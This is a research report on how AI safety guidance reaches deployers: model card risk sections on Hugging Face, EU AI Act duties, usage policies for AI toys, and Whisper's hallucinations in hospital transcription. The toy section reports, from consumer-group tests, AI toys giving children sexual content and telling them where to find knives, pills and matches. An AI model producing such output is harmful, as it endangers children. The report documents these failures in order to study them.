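Model cards, AI's nearest equivalent to printed clinical guidelines, were proposed in 2019 by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, inspired partly by nutrition labels on food. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *RiskRAG* that the cards were meant to standardize ethical reporting, state a model's purpose, and record its risks and limitations. Someone who didn't train the model should be able to tell from its card whether it suits the job. The card for a speech-recognition model, for example, might list the accents the developer tested and advise against putting unchecked transcripts in medical records.

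Most research on model cards uses Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports that the site held just over 3 million public models in September 2026. Each model has its own page, which displays a text file from the uploader as the model card. Nobody reviews the text for balance or completeness. Companies that keep their models closed publish cards on their own websites, so counts from Hugging Face provide little information about those cards.

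### How many cards mention risks

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found that 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card. Of those cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations.

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did a similar count for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* in July 2024, when Hugging Face had 461,181 model cards. Their software found sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or related subjects in 64,116 cards (14%), and 96% of these sections were exact duplicates of others.

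Those figures mostly reflect developers leaving the risk section blank rather than copying one another's warnings. In 52,983 of the cards, the section contained only the default template, which asks the author to describe the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, stated any risk, and 2,672 of these had wording of their own.

The researchers also checked the 2022 cards and found that 4,179 of them, or 13%, stated a risk. The drop from 17% to 14% therefore greatly understates how far the share of cards with real risk information fell. The number of such cards more than doubled, but the total grew about fourteenfold. Hugging Face released a new template and a card-writing tool in December 2022, between the two counts, which probably explains many of the blank sections.

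A vendor choosing a popular model is much more likely to find a warning than one choosing a model at random. *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) examined models with at least three "likes" and found that the share of cards with a risk section rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over the three years to September 2023. The analysis searched for headings, so it may have counted blank templates. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, and 39 of the 100 most downloaded models had a limitations section.

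The 2026 counts do not show whether the share is rising. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran a documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. These figures are hard to compare with the 14% because they leave out the least-used models. The tool also seems to miss a lot, since it recorded an intended use for none of the models, while *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of the 18 popular cards it sampled.

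The share of models with any card grew from 43% in 2022 to 60% in 2024 and 66% in 2026, but more cards do not necessarily mean more detail about risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that they often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

Competition may discourage developers from disclosing risks. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, studied 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that those reporting evaluations of their models were generally more likely to document risks. A group of 789 high performers on the site's largest competitive leaderboard was an exception and documented risks less. A leaderboard ranks models by test scores, so listing flaws does nothing to improve an entrant's position. This is unfortunate because a high ranking is an obvious reason to choose a model.

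### What happens when someone adapts a model

Many models on Hugging Face are adapted from others. A developer downloads an existing model, fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), and uploads the result as a new model with its own page and card. Others may then fine-tune that version. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the site's model families and found that IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations.

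Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million models and found that documentation gets shorter as models are adapted. Where both the original and the adapted model had cards, the original's was on average about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of adapted models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated," probably because the fine-tuning software wrote part of the text.

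A short card can still be useful if it directs readers to the original model's warnings, and some cards do. But *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or a card with no useful information about the model they came from. Even the informative cards often named only the first model in the family and left out the version in between. Hugging Face also lets uploaders tag the parent model separately, but not all of them do.

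The opposite approach is to copy the original warning in full. This preserves the information and may be enough if fine-tuning changed little, but it can also mislead. Suppose a developer tests a model on English news articles and reports few errors, and a vendor then fine-tunes it on Spanish medical notes. The copied section would still report few errors, but the developer's tests provide almost no evidence of how the model performs on those notes.

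Some warnings are also easier to act on than others. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) contrasts two cards that both mention bias. The card for the language model albert-base-v2 includes code that shows how its predictions differ for men and women, which a vendor could run on its own version of the model. The card for OPT-13B-Nerys-v2 only lists gender, profession, race and religion as potentially relevant, which gives a vendor nothing to test.

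Legal restrictions can also disappear when a model is adapted. Among about 320,000 pairs of original and adapted models, Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15%, usually to more permissive terms. The licence for Google's Gemma models restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement. Developers who replaced this licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those restrictions. The change may breach the original terms, but the next person to download the model would have no obvious reason to suspect a breach.

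### Risks in the cards and harms in the news

Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract every risk the cards mentioned, then removed repeats, leaving 2,863 distinct risks. To see whether the cards warn about the right risks, they compared the kinds of risk they found with those in 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures drawn from media reports.

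| Kind of risk | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

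The largest gap is in malicious use, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot. It matters less for guidance than one would expect from its size, because a model card will not deter a fraudster who makes a fake video of a politician. An honest deployer does need to know if outsiders can misuse its chatbot, but in many of the recorded cases, someone chose the tool in order to deceive.

The low figure for overreliance is more doubtful. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) classified 874 incidents from the same database and put 30.9% of them under irresponsible or unintended use, a broader category than the table's that includes overreliance. In one typical case, an employer let software decide whom to lay off, and nobody checked its decisions. Gao and colleagues could assign several causes to one incident, and 15.1% of incidents involved both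 an unreliable model and a user who trusted it too much or used it for something it wasn't built for. In the table, where the shares add up to 100%, such an incident would probably appear only as a system failure.

The count that allows an incident to have several causes is more useful for guidance aimed at deployers, because it identifies incidents in which the deployer could have acted differently. Model cards could address many of these incidents. Some of the cards that state risks advise against relying on the model alone for medical decisions or legal advice. But Liang and colleagues found that only 8.1% of completed sections on a model's uses discussed misuse or uses outside its intended scope.

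Both comparisons depend on what journalists report. A deepfake scam makes a better story than a clinic whose chatbot is slightly worse at understanding older patients, so the database probably understates slow or undramatic harms.

### What developers check when they choose a model

A good card helps only if the people building products read it. Gao and colleagues investigated this by interviewing 18 people who build software on existing models. They recruited 13 by contacting 667 Hugging Face users and the other five through their own professional networks. They then surveyed 86 practitioners through an online research platform.

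Few interviewees described studying a model's risks before choosing it. Five said they looked up information about the model, such as research papers or test results, and one of them also inspected its files for malicious code. Three examined the model's training data, usually by reading a sample or a published description. Eight said they trusted the company behind the model to have followed good safety practices, and four trusted popular models, libraries or datasets to be sound.

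Testing was much more common, and 14 of the 18 said they tested or evaluated safety themselves. The quality of that testing varied. Some teams combined automatic scoring with human review, while one interviewee picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Testing can reveal problems that no card mentions, so skipping the card is not always careless. But a few random questions are unlikely to expose a rare fault that the original developer already knows about.

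The survey cannot show what share of developers read model cards. To keep it short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, and fewer than half had mentioned looking up information about a model. Its results show that developers want better information. When respondents rated a list of challenges from 1 to 5, poor documentation averaged 4.26, tied for the highest with a shortage of staff. One interviewee complained that the published tests often did not match the task or field. Another said no measure existed for deciding whether a model was "safe enough." Respondents also wanted clearer policies. One interviewee's company prohibited "untrusted" software libraries without defining the word, so developers sometimes had to decide for themselves what it meant.

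The people who make these complaints also write documentation, and they often neglect it. Keeping clear records was among the least common safety practices in the survey. One interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility if something went wrong. A warning written for that purpose may protect its author without telling the next developer when the model fails and what to do about it.

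### Tests of better cards

Adding a model card seems to increase downloads, though the evidence is mixed. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Liang and colleagues compared weekly downloads of these models and 92 similar ones over the three weeks before and after the change. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a plausible range of 11% to 48%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group, but the American Thanksgiving holiday fell in that batch's follow-up period and may have hidden an effect.

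The study measured models' popularity, not whether people used them safely. Someone may download a model because its new card explains how to install it, and never read the section on limitations. The more useful finding may be that each card took about 40 minutes to write. At that rate, one person could write cards for the 1,000 most downloaded models in about 17 working weeks. This estimate assumes that the original developers have already tested for risks and made the results available.

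RiskRAG automates part of this work. Given a model, it searches 2,672 existing cards with distinct risk information and 649 reports of real incidents, then uses a language model to draft a report from what it finds. The report lists likely uses of the model, the risks of each use, and ways to reduce them. The researchers chose this format after reviewing earlier studies and working with 16 developers.

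Two studies tested RiskRAG's reports. In the first, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring application, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. In the second, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for media industry tasks. With RiskRAG's reports, participants gave better arguments for their choices and decided more cautiously.

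This is better evidence than a count of completed sections because it shows readers using the information to make a decision. But participants had an assigned task and the report in front of them. At a real vendor, someone would have to look for the report, and a manager might already have chosen the cheaper model. Neither study followed a model into deployment. A generated report may also look more authoritative than it is. RiskRAG can suggest risks seen in similar models, but someone still has to test whether this model has them.

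Another remedy is to prompt authors while they write. Bhat and colleagues built DocML to do this, as described in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). According to *RiskRAG*, such tools improve reports of technical risks but often fail to connect those risks to particular uses. The benefit, again, is to the documentation itself. Prompts alone may not be enough, since nearly 53,000 cards contained the Hugging Face template's request for risk information with no answer.

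No study described here measured whether a better card led a deployer to add a human check, restrict a product's use or abandon an unsuitable model. If the medical trials are any guide, a better card alone would change practice only a little.

### What European law requires developers to pass on

The European Union has made some of this documentation compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different kinds of task, to give firms that build products on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. An annex lists required items, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and the technical requirements for integrating it into a product. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, provides a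 standard form that marks which items go to these firms. Developers must also prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission has been able to fine them for breaches since August 2026.

In the clinic example, Article 53 would get the information to the vendor but does not require the developer to send it to the clinic.

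The Act also partly exempts many of the models on Hugging Face. Developers of free, open-source models need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that uploading a model is not enough to qualify. The licence must let people use and modify the model freely, and the developer must publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on how to use it. A developer who leaves the card blank and names no licence may therefore be wrong to assume the exemption applies.

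In September 2026, soon after fines under the AI Act became possible, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards. Only 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, and 94% of those included a statement about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some statements declared that the model complied, while others assigned responsibility for compliance to users. The statements covered who was responsible more than how anyone had met the requirements.

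The count suggests that developers who mention the Act often use the card to assign responsibility, as the interviewee who wrote disclaimers did. It does not measure how many developers break the law, because many uploaders have no duty under Article 53, a card can contain the required information without naming the Act, and a company may send its documentation to customers privately.

There is even less evidence that anyone reads the documents. Hugging Face users can comment on a model's page. Among more than a million of these discussions, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 41 that mentioned the EU AI Act. Fifteen of the 41 alleged a violation, often a missing licence or a copyright problem. One user started ten of those 15, and in three cases other people reported that user for spam. No published study appears to measure how many vendors open the documentation they receive under Article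 53, or what they change after reading it.

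## Usage policies and children's toys built on commercial models

A usage policy, unlike a model card, contractually binds every company that buys access to a developer's model. Talking toys are a useful test of what such a policy achieves because outsiders can buy the toys and question them, and hardly anyone disputes the rule that toy makers should keep harmful content away from children.

### How a usage policy binds a customer

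A toy maker that wants to make a talking bear opens an account with a model developer and ticks a box to accept the terms, which include the usage policy. When a child speaks, the toy maker's software turns the speech into text and sends it to the model along with standing instructions, such as "act as a friendly bear". The bear then speaks the model's reply.

The toy maker is also responsible for people who never see the terms. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes customers responsible for ensuring that their users comply with the law. A four-year-old cannot agree to a policy, so in practice the toy maker has to build a product that stays within the rules whatever the child asks.

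After sign-up, OpenAI relies largely on automated monitoring. It runs classifiers, programs that sort text by whether it appears to break a rule, and offers customers filtering tools for their own products. If it finds a violation, it can suspend the customer's account, and every product that depends on that account then loses access to the model, at least until the maker finds another supplier.

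### What developers require for children's products

OpenAI lets companies build children's products under certain conditions. The "Keep minors safe" clause of its policy in force in October 2025 prohibited using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualize people under 18. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* also requires customers to obey child-protection and privacy laws and take "reasonable steps" to keep content safe and suitable for the child's age. Before handling personal data from children under 13, customers must set up zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the conversations. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a revision effective 20 November clarified the protections for children and teenagers.

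Google's written policy is stricter. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that Google prohibits companies from using its Gemini programming interface in products for under-18s. This rule is easier to check than "reasonable steps," because a toy for five-year-olds breaks it regardless of how the toy behaves. But Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that the consumer group US PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

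Developers set separate age limits for their own chatbots. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic sets the minimum at 18. A toy maker can therefore offer a three-year-old a product built on a model whose developer would bar the same child from its own chatbot. That could be reasonable if the toy maker adds enough protection, but the child's safety then depends heavily on the toy maker.

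In March 2026, PIRG tested how closely developers examine new customers by applying for access under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the planned product. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers intended to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

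### The Kumma bear

PIRG had already found problems with AI toys. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four, one of which could not stay online long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio, unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name; and Miko 3, a small robot on wheels.

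Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could choose another model on a web page. With GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes also suggesting that they ask an adult. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when running a model from the French developer Mistral, so OpenAI's policy did not govern that answer.

In brief chats, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex and drugs, although Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject. In longer conversations, lasting between ten minutes and an hour, Kumma described sexual practices in detail and introduced new ones without prompting, including role play between teachers and students. One of these conversations began with the cartoon *Peppa Pig*.

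The researchers raised "kink" themselves, which few young children would do, and the toys did not always answer the same question the same way. The tests show what Kumma could say but don't measure how often a child would hear it.

The other toys did better, though Miko 3 told users where to find matches. Curio's privacy notice lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's information, so Grok and Kumma may have used models from the same developer with very different results. Miko 3 appeared to retain almost nothing between questions, which probably made it a duller companion but gave conversations little chance to drift. Both cases suggest that the toy maker's design choices mattered a great deal.

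PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Within a week, OpenAI announced that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. FoloToy withdrew all its products and promised a company-wide safety audit. It resumed sales before the end of the month, after what it called a "full week" of review and testing, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*.

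It is unclear which model the bear used after that. FoloToy's web page offered owners GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, which Landymore took as a sign that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. But the news agency AFP reported that FoloToy's website listed Kumma as running on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy remained cut off. FoloToy may have been advertising falsely, or it may have regained access through a new account or another company's.

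PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a clear improvement in Kumma and serious failures in two other toys.

| Toy | Earlier PIRG test | November 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, from FoloToy | November 2025: graphic sexual content in long chats; said where to find knives, pills and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats |
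| Smart AI Bunny, from Alilo | December 2025: listed sexual practices and objects after about 20 minutes | Gave sexually explicit answers again; said where to find knives, bleach and batteries |
| AI Panda, from GoLabs | None | Gave sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |

### Where the rule failed

FoloToy almost certainly accepted OpenAI's policy, because it had an account for OpenAI to suspend. But accepting the terms does not prove that they reached the people who design and test the bear. The public record does not show whether those people knew about the rule before November 2025, though they very likely knew after the suspension.

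FoloToy seems to have adopted at least part of the rule. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the company told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. This adaptation may have been harmful, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's filters would have stopped the conversations. Kumma's partial refusals in short chats could have come from FoloToy's system or from GPT-4o's own training.

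The clearest failure was in fidelity to the policy. OpenAI required customers to protect minors from sexual content, but the toy bear Kumma produced a lot of it. In August 2025, three months before PIRG published its tests, OpenAI had said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A toy maker that checked its bear with a few quick questions could have concluded that it was safe. A requirement to take "reasonable steps" sets a goal but does not specify how long to test a conversation, which subjects to raise or how many bad answers are too many. Requiring several hour-long test conversations before sale would be easier to follow and to check.

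Whether the improvement lasts is harder to judge. Kumma's good result a year later is encouraging, particularly if FoloToy had changed the underlying model in the meantime. The improvement could have come from a better model, a better filter or the attention of journalists. Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy changed the toy after its audit, but another toy maker cannot copy the fix without knowing which change worked. If owners can still choose between models, a test of one setting is also weak evidence about the others.

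Bad publicity does not always lead to a lasting fix. Alilo, which said its bunny used a smaller version of GPT-4o, told NBC News in December 2025 that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review." The following November, PIRG concluded that any changes Alilo had made were insufficient.

These failures extend beyond a few badly made toys. In Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), testers judged 27% of the answers from three AI toys inappropriate for children, despite the toys' safeguards. One of the three, Miko 3, had refused most of PIRG's questions about dangerous objects.

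### Custom chatbots on OpenAI's own platform

A developer might reasonably say that it cannot see how a toy uses its model. But OpenAI can see much more of what happens in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and publish in its online store. OpenAI hosts them, so it has both the instructions and the conversations. If poor visibility were the main obstacle to enforcement, violations should be rare among custom GPTs.

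Two audits from 2024 suggest that usage policy violations were easy to find. One of them, *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), gathered 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 "Actions," which let GPTs exchange data with outside services. Several Actions collected passwords or other sensitive information, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed the data they collected, but the rest did not necessarily break OpenAI's rules.

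*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs that seemed risky. It describes problems including virtual girlfriends, copyright infringement and academic fraud, all of which relate to OpenAI's policies. Because the sample consisted of suspicious cases, it cannot show how common violations were across the store.

OpenAI may have tightened its enforcement since then. But the audits weaken the argument from visibility, because OpenAI could have found the password-collecting Actions just as the researchers did. Someone would still have to look for them, and checking more than 100,000 chatbots takes far more work than checking a few toys.

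### What developers asked of their customers

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, examined the wider problem in two reports in 2024. The first criticized developers for letting other companies build on their models without required safety features. The second, about six months later, reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The center's *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reported that none of the six had made the changes the center had recommended.

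The follow-up report set four priorities: ways for end users to report problems, tools for keeping content safe, standardized transparency reports, and documentation that helps deployers comply. The think tank was grading companies against its own proposals. It looked only at public policies, so it would have missed any additional requirements in private contracts with large customers.

Developers have since made some progress on tools and documentation. OpenAI has guidance on under-18s and has published ready-written teen-safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open model for classifying content. A small toy maker could use these policies instead of writing its own, although rules written for teenagers may not suit a toy bunny that Alilo markets for three-year-olds.

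Public reporting has improved less. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organizations and found that the leaders had made moderate progress in reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations, while the rest had made limited progress. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what share of customers break a usage policy, or what share of those lose access.

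A parent who hears a toy say something alarming may not know which model developer to tell. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter complaining that toy makers do not adequately disclose which models they use or how they test their products.

### How much responsibility belongs to the developer

OpenAI says that its rules apply to every customer and that it monitors for harm to minors and acts against violators. There is a good case for leaving much of the safety work to toy makers, who choose the audience, write the toy's instructions and decide how much of a conversation it remembers. A developer with a huge number of customers cannot test every product.

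OpenAI's zero data retention rule keeps young children's conversations from being stored, but it would also leave OpenAI with little to examine if a parent complained a week later. Automated checks would have to catch the problem during the conversation.

R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research on AI toys, argues that model developers are leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties." A developer is the only party that can see traffic from all the toys that use its model, and it can withdraw the model from any of them. In the Kumma case, OpenAI announced the suspension only after PIRG published its findings. Either OpenAI's monitoring missed the problem or the company had not yet acted on what it found.

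Withdrawing a model does not necessarily remove a toy from sale. Kumma already offered a Mistral model, and FoloToy's website soon listed Coze as its supplier. Retailers can block the product itself. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. They had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many of them promoted for children as young as three but listed for ages 16 to 18. Such labels make it easy to evade a rule that applies only to "children's products". According to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to withdraw two of the toys PIRG tested, and California will pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s from 1 January.

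The critics have the stronger case on checking toys before and shortly after they go on sale. PIRG linked more than 20 toys to OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review. At Kumma's price, buying one of each would cost OpenAI about $2,000, and Kumma's worst answers emerged in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour. OpenAI would first need to know which of its customers make toys. If it asked at sign-up, honest customers would tell it, and a false answer would give it a clear reason to close the account.

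## AI transcription and prediction tools in hospitals

Many hospitals use AI to turn consultations into written notes or to predict which patients are at risk. Hospitals are usually better placed than toy makers to act on safety guidance, because many employ patient safety staff and outside bodies already inspect them.

### The warning on Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone can download and build into a product. In the model card on Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, OpenAI advises against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts," where errors could do serious damage, and strongly recommends testing it in the setting where it will be used. OpenAI also says that transcripts may contain text nobody spoke, which AI researchers call hallucination. It suggests this happens because Whisper predicts the likely next word while transcribing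 the audio, so some of its output can come from the prediction alone.

This warning is clearer than most because it describes a fault, a use to avoid and a precaution. Its weak point is the phrase "decision-making contexts," which a vendor could in good faith read as either including or excluding consultation notes. Writing up a consultation is not itself a decision, but the next doctor may choose a drug based on the notes.

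*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. The researchers used 13,140 interview recordings, averaging ten seconds each, from 437 people. Some of these people had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed the recordings in April and May 2023, searched for passages that differed between runs, and checked the results by hand. They found invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, possibly because people with aphasia pause for longer.

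Thirty-eight percent of the transcripts with invented text contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or a false statement about someone's health. The Associated Press later reported that Whisper had invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics."

At a rate of 1.4%, a 15-minute consultation would produce about one invented passage, since it contains 90 ten-second stretches. This is only an illustration, because a clinic's recordings differ from these interviews and vendors often modify the model. OpenAI also improved Whisper. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Speech-to-text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies had no comparable problems with any of the 187. The comparison favours those services, because the researchers had picked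 recordings on which Whisper failed, but it suggests that vendors had alternatives.

According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper still writes sentences when a recording contains no speech, and developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which a newer version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Much of that text was filler, such as repeated acknowledgments or applause markers, which a doctor would probably notice in a medical note. But consultations do contain silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

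### How the warning changed on its way to clinics

In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a tool that Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool transcribes consultations and drafts medical notes. Nabla estimated that clinicians had used it for 7 million visits. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) described medical centres as rushing to adopt Whisper despite OpenAI's warning. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two sources are not independent.

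Officials at Nabla, the vendor, told the Associated Press that they knew Whisper could invent text, the problem OpenAI had warned about, and were addressing it. Two days later, Nabla (2024) published a fuller reply. The company said it had spent three years and $5 million collecting and labelling 7,000 hours of medical conversations to train its own version of Whisper. Professional medical scribes evaluated each new version of the note-writing model. Nabla's software also split every note into facts and used a language model to look for evidence of each one in the transcript and the patient's other information.

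This was a serious effort, and it arguably followed OpenAI's advice to test the model in context. But the last check can pass a fact that Whisper invented, because the invented sentence is in the transcript and counts as evidence. Catching such errors reliably would require the recording, which Nabla erased by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the Associated Press, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

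Nabla erased recordings to protect patients' privacy, which is a reasonable concern. Clinicians could keep the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Otherwise, they had to rely on memory when they reviewed the note. It is easier to overlook a false sentence in a fluent draft than to write one yourself, although Nabla pointed out that doctors who write notes from scratch also rely on memory.

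Nabla also said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue in 9 million visits. This is weak evidence that hallucination was rare, because users can report only the errors they notice. The reply gave no error rate, so a hospital could not use it to judge how well the safeguards worked.

Nabla, the intermediary, changed the guidance that reached clinicians. OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses. Nabla decided that a modified model with extra checks was safe enough for medical notes, and told clinicians to review and edit each note before exporting it. A clinician could follow that instruction without learning that OpenAI had advised against high-risk uses, or that errors are likely to occur at silences.

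Companies that only distribute Whisper have also changed the warning. In its catalogue entry for *openai-whisper-large*, Microsoft tells customers to use the model "with caution in high-risk domains," which is weaker than advising them not to use it there. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use" and links to OpenAI's model card, but readers see the warning only if they follow the link. NVIDIA's terms place the risk of harm on whoever downloads the model.

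### Checking medical notes in 2026

Nabla's account of its safeguards was still on its website in 2026. If it remains accurate, the clinician who saw the patient still makes the final check on a note. However, Nabla told the Associated Press in 2024 that its requirement for clinicians to approve notes could change, and in April 2026 it published an article titled "Human in the Loop or Human in the Way?"

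A growing number of hospitals have reason to check AI-written text. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI within their electronic health records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. These figures include uses other than transcription.

A hospital could check its notes without keeping every recording. With patients' consent, it could save the audio of 200 randomly chosen visits and pay someone to compare each recording with the final note. If 1% of notes contained an invented statement, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one. The hospital would also learn whether its clinicians had caught the errors before approving the notes.

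### Whether hospitals test prediction tools

Much better evidence exists on prediction tools, which estimate risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital within a month. These tools need local testing because one that works well at a large city hospital may do worse at a rural hospital with older patients. A hospital can check a tool's accuracy by comparing its predictions for past patients with what happened to them. It can check for bias by seeing whether the tool makes more mistakes for some groups than others.

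*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used prediction tools built into their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of these hospitals reported testing at least some of their tools.

| What hospitals evaluated | At least some tools, 2023 | At least some tools, 2024 | All or most tools, 2023 | All or most tools, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
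|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that tested any tools hardly changed, but those that did test became more thorough. The largest gain was in the share that checked all or most of their tools for bias, which rose by 13 percentage points in a year.

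Figures on monitoring after launch are the best available evidence of whether hospitals sustain safety practices. A tool can become less accurate when a hospital changes its treatments, patients or record-keeping, so testing it only at the start is not enough. In a 2024 survey, 58% of hospitals reported monitoring all or most of their tools, while about two in five did not or did not know. The survey had not covered monitoring before, so it cannot show a trend. It also did not cover how often hospitals monitored their tools or whether anyone acted on the results.

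Hospitals reported these practices themselves, and Ontario's surgical checklist is a reason to treat such reports cautiously. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, yet one in five respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for bias. Almost nobody said outright that their hospital did no testing. Only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences in size, location and other characteristics, but hospitals that take AI oversight seriously may still have been more willing to answer.

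An earlier study of the 2023 survey, led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, seemed more pessimistic. According to Healthcare Dive, it found that 61% of hospitals with prediction tools tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. These are close to the 2023 figures for testing all or most tools, so the two analyses probably differ mainly in what they counted as testing.

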